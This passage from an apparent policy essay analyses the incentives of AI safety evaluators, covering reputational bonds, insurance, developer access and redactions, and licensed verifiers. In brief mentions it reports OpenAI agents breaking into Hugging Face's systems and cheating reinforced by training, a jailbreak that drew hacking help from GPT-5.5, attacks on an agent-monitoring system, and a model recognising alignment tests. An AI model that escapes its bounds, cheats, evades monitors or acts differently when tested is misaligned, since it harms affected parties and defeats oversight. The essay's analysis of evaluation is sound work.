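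Irregular's figure is the valuation it was negotiating with investors in September 2026. METR is a nonprofit, so it has no rents in the usual sense. Its 2024 tax filing, summarised in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, shows revenue of $13.6 million, almost all from donations. The estimate assumes that donors would otherwise give the same amount every year forever, and that a scandal would end all donations.

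Three of the harms come from earlier cases or from the size of the auditor's business. The other two come from Trout, who puts the cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion worldwide and the cost of the Covid-19 pandemic at roughly $16 trillion for the United States alone.

| Auditor and year | Source | Estimated bond | Harm for comparison | Bond relative to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
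| EY, fiscal 2026 | Bramwell | $114 billion | Wirecard shareholders' claims, about $10 billion | 11 times |
| Moody's, 2025 | Moody's | $86 billion | A 1% loss on the debt it rated that year, $66 billion (estimate) | 1.3 times |
| TÜV Rheinland, 2025 | TÜV Rheinland | €4.8 billion | €16,555 for each of 400,000 women with PIP implants, €6.6 billion (estimate) | 73% |
| Irregular, 2026 | Globes | $1.5 billion | A cyberattack like NotPetya, $10 billion | 15% |
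| METR, 2024 | ProPublica | $270 million | A catastrophe as costly as Covid-19 was to the United States, $16 trillion | 0.002% |

These ratios depend heavily on which auditor's bond is compared with which harm. METR's bond would be almost 3% of the damage from NotPetya, while EY's would be less than 1% of the cost of the pandemic. EY's bond looks large relative to the harm from a failed audit mainly because false accounts can rarely cost investors more than the company was worth, whereas the harm from a dangerous AI model has no such limit.

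The ratio for EY also overstates what EY had at stake in the Wirecard audits. EY's national firms are separate businesses, and the German audit firm has revenue of only €852 million a year. On the same assumptions, the German firm's bond is about €1.7 billion, a fifth of the shareholders' claims.

Other nonprofits that work on AI safety are also small. Funders committed over $30 million to the research group FAR.AI in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of about $2.2 million to Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers. These sums would have to grow more than a thousandfold before losing them could be significant compared with a trillion dollars of harm.

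### Evaluators with a short future

An evaluator's bond is smaller if it does not expect to stay in business for long. At 5% interest, rents of $5 million a year forever are worth $100 million. If the owners expect those rents to end in three years, the bond is only $13.6 million.

Selling the company need not shrink the bond so much, because a buyer who values its good name will pay for it. But the owners have little reason to worry about failures that surface after the sale. Venture investors usually make their money by selling their shares, and several evaluators now have such investors. Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures led the funding round that Irregular announced in 2025. Apollo Research (2026) left its nonprofit structure to become a company with a stated public purpose, and raised money to build products that monitor AI agents.

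The market may also change so much that a good name loses its value. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that the tasks behind its best-known measure of AI ability mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, and that leading models could already complete many of them, so METR was building longer ones. An evaluator that fails to replace its tests in time will lose its business even if its old tests were excellent. If this or some other change has a 20% chance each year of ending an evaluator's rents, rents of $5 million a year are worth about $16 million instead of $100 million.

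Growth has the opposite effect. Irregular's 2025 revenue was tiny compared with its valuation, so nearly all of its value lay in business it had yet to win. Founders who expect to run a much larger company in ten years have good reason to be careful now.

### A disaster that closes the whole market

After an ordinary scandal, careful auditors can win the lax auditor's clients, as Arthur Andersen's rivals did. They would have no clients to win if one disaster ended the market for everyone. Trout compares this to nuclear power, which the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back for a generation. If an "AI Three Mile Island" led governments to stop the development of advanced models, developers would have no new models to test, and careful evaluators would close along with lax ones.

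This prospect strengthens the incentive to be careful in one respect. An evaluator that misses the danger loses its business even if nobody blames it, so a no longer matters.

But the evaluator can also lose its business through a competitor's mistake. Suppose it has four competitors, and each has a 2% chance a year of letting through a disaster that closes the market. Even if the evaluator never makes a mistake, its $5 million a year is worth about $36 million instead of $100 million. Its competitors' laxity therefore gives it less reason to be careful. All five would gain if everyone took more care, but each would prefer the others to pay for it.

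The evaluator's loss also stops growing once it has lost everything. It would lose the same amount of money in a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion as in one that kills most of humanity. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it could owe more in damages than it can pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists this among the reasons that the threat of lawsuits may not make AI developers careful enough. Reputation has the same limit, since a firm cannot lose more future income than it would have earned.

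A smaller disaster might even increase demand for evaluators, if governments responded by requiring more tests. Some of the new work could go to the evaluator that had failed.

### People who care about the harm itself

Many people who test AI models want to prevent a catastrophe whether or not it would hurt their employer. METR describes its mission as gathering evidence "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". When the possible harm is very large, even a weak desire to prevent it can outweigh concern for reputation.

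Suppose the evaluator's staff would give up one dollar of the evaluator's money to prevent $1,000 of harm to other people. A harm of $1 trillion then counts for $1 billion in their decision, ten times the $100 million that the evaluator itself would lose. They would spend up to $1.1 million on the extra tests, compared with $100,000 if they cared only about reputation. They would also try to prevent failures that might never surface or that nobody would blame on them.

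This motive may do more than reputation to keep some AI evaluators careful today. But outsiders cannot easily tell how strong it is, and they cannot take it away from an evaluator that does poor work. Sincere people can also be wrong about which tests matter. The motive may weaken as an organisation hires more people and takes on investors. Apollo Research has tried to guard against this by reserving one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first.

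Even a well-intentioned auditor needs money to run tests. The extra tests in the example would cost $5 million, about 60% of METR's total spending in 2024. In late 2025 METR said that each of its three main lines of work could use about that much in 2026. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that fundraising limits its hiring to some degree, especially given what AI companies pay. She added that METR is "not immune from conflicting incentives".

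### Putting an insurer's money behind the judgment

Since no evaluator is large enough to put up a trillion dollars, several proposals would have someone richer share the risk. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, argues that the law should require AI developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that misjudged a developer's safety would have to pay claims from its own capital, even if everyone still trusted its judgment.

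The insurer can have reason to be careful even if it covers only part of the harm. The $5 million tests cut the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points, so they are worth their cost to anyone who would lose more than $5 billion in a disaster. That threshold is 50 times the evaluator's bond but only 0.5% of the harm.

An insurer can inspect developers, charge safer ones less, and refuse to cover those that ignore its standards. It could also require an independent evaluation before issuing a policy. Fortune (2026) reported that insurers or investors could force AI companies to accept safety audits. An insurer would lose money by relying on a report that was too favourable, so it would have more reason than a developer to choose a careful evaluator.

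Insurance can also make developers less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes. It reduces harm overall only if the insurer's checks outweigh this effect. In the 2025 paper, Trout argues that the checks are most likely to outweigh it for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers and competitors do little to discourage those. Trout now works for a company that insures AI, but finished the research before joining it.

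### Insurers lack loss records too

Insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, and none exist for AI catastrophes. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that generative AI fails three standard tests of insurability. Insurers do not know how often losses will happen or how large they could get, and they cannot see how their clients use AI. Many have so far responded by trying to avoid the risk, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

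Nuclear power suggests that insurers can sometimes estimate risk without a long record of accidents. According to Trout, insurers estimated early on, and roughly correctly, that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, while the latest government report at the time had estimated once in 20,000. Insurers had good reason not to be optimistic, because they would have to pay for an accident. But reactors change slowly, whereas an AI developer may replace its best model several times during one policy. Trout accepts that this is a bigger problem than the lack of records, and proposes that insurers keep testing the models they cover.

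The shortage of capital may be harder to overcome. CSIS reports that specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per client, and that OpenAI reportedly could not get more than about $300 million of cover. That is 0.03% of a $1 trillion harm, and 6% of the $5 billion needed to make the extra tests worthwhile.

More insurers would not necessarily solve this. Insurers can usually pay large claims because only a few clients have an accident in the same year, but one faulty model could harm thousands of businesses at once. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many limited their cover for terrorism or stopped offering it, and the American government had to intervene.

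Trout's preferred solution is a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that the AI developers would own together. Each member would help pay for the others' disasters and so have a reason to insist that the others operate safely. Trout would have the government require catastrophe insurance if necessary, and would not let a developer meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. A mutual directly addresses the free-riding that makes a market-ending disaster more likely. But the same disaster could ruin all its members, leaving them unable to pay when the mutual needed them to.

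Catastrophe bonds avoid that problem by collecting the money first. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a scheme in which investors put money into a separate fund and the developer pays them regular interest for taking the risk. Investors can lose their money if there is an event that the contract defines as a catastrophe. Regulators could make such bonds a condition of a developer's licence. But the contract would have to define the catastrophe in advance, and an unfamiliar kind of disaster might not fit the definition.

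CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop, like the one for nuclear accidents, for losses too large for any private insurer. The backstop would help compensate victims, but it would not give evaluators or insurers any more reason to prevent the largest disasters, because taxpayers would bear the cost.

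## Reputation with the AI developers who pay and with the public who rely

An AI evaluator would still need a good reputation with both developers and the public even if an insurer added its own money to the evaluator's stake. Developers want an evaluator that works fast, keeps secrets and is easy to deal with, while the public wants one that finds problems and reports them. A careful evaluator can also be punctual and discreet, so the two reputations conflict only when a developer would prefer to keep a problem undisclosed.

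### A name for leniency

Frenkel (2015), in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, studied this conflict in credit rating agencies and called it "double reputation". An agency wants investors to think it credible and the issuers who pay it to think it lenient. It can have both reputations because the two audiences see different evidence. A bank that has put together a weak mortgage security knows the security is weak. If the agency rates it AAA, the bank learns that the agency is lenient, while investors see only a high rating and no default yet.

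The agency benefits from that lesson only if the bank comes back. A company that borrows once in ten years has little chance to reward leniency, but an investment bank that sells dozens of securities each year can take its next ones to the agency that was lenient. Frenkel concludes that agencies are most likely to inflate ratings in markets with few issuers, which may explain why they did so in structured finance.

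A simplified version, which is not Frenkel's own, shows when the client's opinion wins. Suppose an evaluator has n equal clients, each worth F in future rents, and passing bad work raises its chance of keeping that client by k. Its gain is k × F. If outsiders blame it for a failure, it loses every client, so its expected loss is d × a × n × F. F cancels out, and the evaluator does better by pleasing the client when

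n < k ÷ (d × a)

With k = 0.2, d = 0.05 and a = 0.8, the threshold is five clients, so an evaluator with four would bend and one with ten would not. If failures were a hundred times rarer, the threshold would be 500 clients, far more than any AI evaluator has. If also only a tenth of clients left after a scandal, the threshold would be 5,000, and Irregular says it lost none.

Bouvard and Levy (2018) show in *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets* that a certifier can lose money by becoming too accurate, even if it hides nothing. Suppose 50 sound and 50 unsound companies can each apply for a certificate at a fixed fee of 1. If the certifier passes everyone, buyers ignore the certificate and nobody applies. If it rejects half of the unsound companies, buyers take the certificate seriously, all 100 companies apply and the certifier earns 100. If it rejects nearly all of the unsound companies,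 they stop applying and it earns only 50, so a certifier that rejects half of them has a reason not to improve.

In Bouvard and Levy's model, adding a second certifier helps if each client uses only one, but can do harm if clients collect several certificates. AI developers often use several evaluators for the same AI system, which is the second case. But the model fits AI loosely, because evaluators seldom issue a simple pass and a developer may not know whether its own system is dangerous.

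### Who pays the evaluators and who lets them in

Developers still run most of the tests themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* identifies the organisation responsible for each evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models, and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal and about 166 were by outsiders. The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help to assess. Their funding often comes from the same small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders.

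Developers write the system cards, so this count would miss any outside test that a developer commissioned and then left out.

| Evaluator | Where its money comes from | What developers give it |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations and a small contract with the European AI Office | Unreleased models, internal data and free use of models |
| AVERI | No cash from leading AI companies or their executives | Free use of models from six companies |
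| Apollo Research | Grants at first, now also investors | Reasoning records and, from OpenAI, versions of a model saved during training |
| Irregular | Fees from developers, and investors | Unreleased models |
| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | Models for testing, largely through voluntary cooperation |

METR has never accepted money from AI companies, and it also refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a newer organisation led by Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI. According to the online digest *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI's policy allows free use of models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab.

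These policies remove the fee, but the developer still has power over the evaluator. Without access, METR could still have tested public models, but it could not have written its recent reports on what happens inside the companies. F in the formula above can equally be the value of future access. A developer loses nothing by withdrawing access, whereas a company that drops its accountant has to hire another.

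Developers can also shape the work by controlling access. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators usually get non-public information under individually negotiated contracts that outsiders rarely see, and that developers can strongly influence the scope and timing of the work and whether the results are published. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, three investigators for METR spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, OpenAI reported in its own account, published the same day, that training had reinforced complex cheating.

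Some conditions that developers set for evaluators do not favour the developer. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks evaluators of its models' abilities to run at least one baseline through Codex, its coding tool. A model tested with poor tools looks less capable than it is, so this request tends to make OpenAI's models look more dangerous.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators who own none of its shares and do not depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people are working in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and that the company can still require some redactions. These six do depend on Anthropic operationally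 while the project lasts, although they could leave without losing their salaries.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

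The point about revocable authority is stronger because it would hold even if METR hired only strangers. But it shows only that Anthropic could punish METR for an unwelcome finding, not that METR has softened one.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's 2026 study of Anthropic gives some evidence of how METR behaves. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

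METR also criticised Anthropic's statement, in its public risk report in August, that the speed-up from AI was less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the unpublished version was only just below two, and that Anthropic considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

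Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on anything it had observed in current ones.

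An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would hardly have publicised the gap between the private and public versions. Still, this was not the hardest test, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and some investors would be pleased to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. METR also agreed with Anthropic on whether the models were dangerous, the question that could have caused the company the most trouble. That judgement may be entirely right, but it means nobody has seen what happens when METR calls a leading model too dangerous to use.

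The redactions are more worrying than the tone. METR reported that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but METR said they still have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

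Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The commercial reason for the redactions is plausible. But if METR misread the redacted evidence, no outside researcher can find the mistake, so METR's public reputation gives it little reason to check its reading again. Anthropic's staff can find the mistake, and METR's future access depends on their good opinion rather than the public's.

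Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raised a similar concern before the assessment came out. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Cotra also thought it was too early to talk of "auditing" when companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify.

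Deeper access seems to have made the problem worse. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) described Anthropic's redactions as relatively small and mostly reasonable. Anthropic also added a summary of some redacted information when METR asked for one. A year later, METR had far greater access to the company's research, and much more of what it saw was too sensitive to publish.

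The 2025 review also shows what a good relationship with a developer can achieve. An earlier draft listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, but the published review listed three and nine. Anthropic had corrected many of the faults, which is what a useful reviewer should want. The public saw a better report but fewer of the faults in Anthropic's original reasoning, although METR did disclose how many issues each version listed. American audit inspectors make a similar trade-off with their criticisms of a firm's quality controls.

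For some of these reviews, METR accepted terms that gave Anthropic even more control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions. An unused veto may still affect a review if its writers avoid saying what might provoke it, but METR had bluntly written in May 2026 that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

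### A Gemini test without a public score

AVERI's evaluation of a Google model addressed another conflict between the two sides. An evaluator that sends its questions to a developer's model normally reveals them to the developer, which could then train its next model on them. The developer, in turn, does not want to hand over its model. In summer 2026, AVERI and Google put encrypted questions and an encrypted model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, into a sealed part of a computer in Google's cloud. Both sides had to approve the code before it ran. Google could not see the questions, AVERI could not copy the model, and AVERI alone graded the answers.

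The seal was imperfect because AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code and relied partly on Google's own services to verify that the computer was running the approved program. These limits are reasonable for a first attempt, but they mean AVERI had to partly trust the company it was examining.

AVERI took no payment. It gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a safety score, so the public learned that such a test is possible but not whether Gemini was safe. It would be unfair to call this lax, because the trial was meant to test the method. The trial also doesn't show that AVERI would publish bad news, since the model was older and relatively cheap and the arrangement did not require publication.

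### Who knew that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath

In the dispute over FrontierMath, the developer, OpenAI, had funded the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research institute, created this set of very difficult mathematics problems with help from dozens of mathematicians, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models.

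Some of the mathematicians had not known who was paying for their work. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted in January 2025 that this was a mistake. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership with OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch was preparing a set of problems that OpenAI would not see.

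No evidence emerged that OpenAI had trained on the problems. Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and published a score of about 10%, although the result was unflattering to OpenAI, its funder. The gap between this score and OpenAI's did not prove cheating, since OpenAI may have used a stronger setup, more computing power and a different selection of problems.

Epoch initially put its reputation with its client first when it accepted a secrecy clause that kept information from its contributors. Concern for its reputation with mathematicians and readers then forced it to apologize. The apology came within weeks because the facts became public and clearly concerned Epoch's own conduct. If a test missed a dangerous ability and nobody noticed at the time, public criticism would probably take much longer to follow.

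### What a nonprofit can lose

A nonprofit evaluator that depends on donations would risk losing them if it seemed to have become lenient or lost its independence. Funders are better placed than the public to punish it, because they are few, many know the field well, and each can stop giving. METR announced in its *Updates* in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, more than five times its revenue for all of 2024, although the money may cover several years.

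METR's staff can also punish it. Many could earn more at an AI company, so those who stay presumably care about the work and might leave or speak out if managers suppressed a finding. Cotra's public essay suggests that staff feel free to say uncomfortable things. Outside critics such as Gyges read the details of METR's reports and publicise its conflicts of interest. Residents below a Brazilian dam could not do the same with an engineering firm.

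Evaluators have also published findings unfavourable to developers. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. The UK AI Security Institute found a single technique that made GPT-5.5 give forbidden hacking help on every type of malicious request OpenAI had supplied. In one experiment, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in 52% of samples that the same model recognised an alignment test. OpenAI cites the last two findings approvingly in its guidance.

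These examples are good evidence against the claim that access makes evaluators flatter developers. But a developer can fix a vulnerability and take credit for inviting the test. It would lose far more from a finding that delayed a major release, and the examples do not show how evaluators would handle one. Apollo has argued that developers have the least reason to examine the cases that most need outside evaluation.

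Donors may not always counter the influence of developers. Someone who gives to METR because it has access to the leading companies is partly paying for its good relations with them. If METR lost that access after a harsh report, some donors would admire it, while others might fund an evaluator that still had access. Because a small group of funders supports much of the field, several evaluators could also share the same blind spot.

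### Licensed verifiers

Lawmakers have proposed to change these incentives by licensing private verifiers, usually called independent verification organisations. The government would set safety outcomes, and licensed organisations would compete to check whether developers achieve them.

- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, which would also report to federal overseers. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and it was not law by 4 December. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the revised version would let a federal regulator block dangerous models but sets no binding safety standards.
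- California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private organisation. It failed in the 2026 session.
- Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 that creates a pilot lasting several years. The state may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it.

Supporters include the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls the idea "regulatory markets", and the policy writer Dean Ball, who compares it to bank supervision. They argue that legislators understand advanced AI less well than its developers do, and that fixed rules would soon be out of date. Private verifiers could hire experts, keep their standards current and compete to improve them.

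The main objection, from AI Frontiers, is that developers would typically still choose and pay their verifiers. Competition would then reward the verifier that developers like best, much as competition from Fitch seems to have made Moody's and S&P more lenient. AI Frontiers favors compulsory insurance instead.

Licensing adds a third audience, a regulator that can inspect a verifier's files and withdraw its licence without waiting for a catastrophe. Europe now supervises its medical certifiers this way. The FRONTIER Act's reporting requirement would also help, because a developer could no longer be the only one to hear bad news.

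By contrast, a legal shield like the one in SB 813 would make a certificate valuable even if nobody trusted the verifier, much as regulation once made credit ratings valuable. Connecticut's weaker protection carries a smaller risk of the same kind.

Illinois has gone further than a pilot with SB 315, a law that from January 2028 will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits every year and publish summaries. This should make it harder for a developer to punish a critical auditor by forgoing audits altogether, but the developer can still replace that auditor with a friendlier one.

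Brundage has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select", or a fund that the whole industry pays into. If a public body assigned the evaluators, a lenient evaluator would gain nothing by pleasing the developer, and k in the formula would fall to about zero. The evaluator could still save money by doing less work, so somebody would have to inspect its work. The evaluator would also need a legal right to the developer's models and records, because otherwise the developer could obstruct an evaluator it had not chosen.
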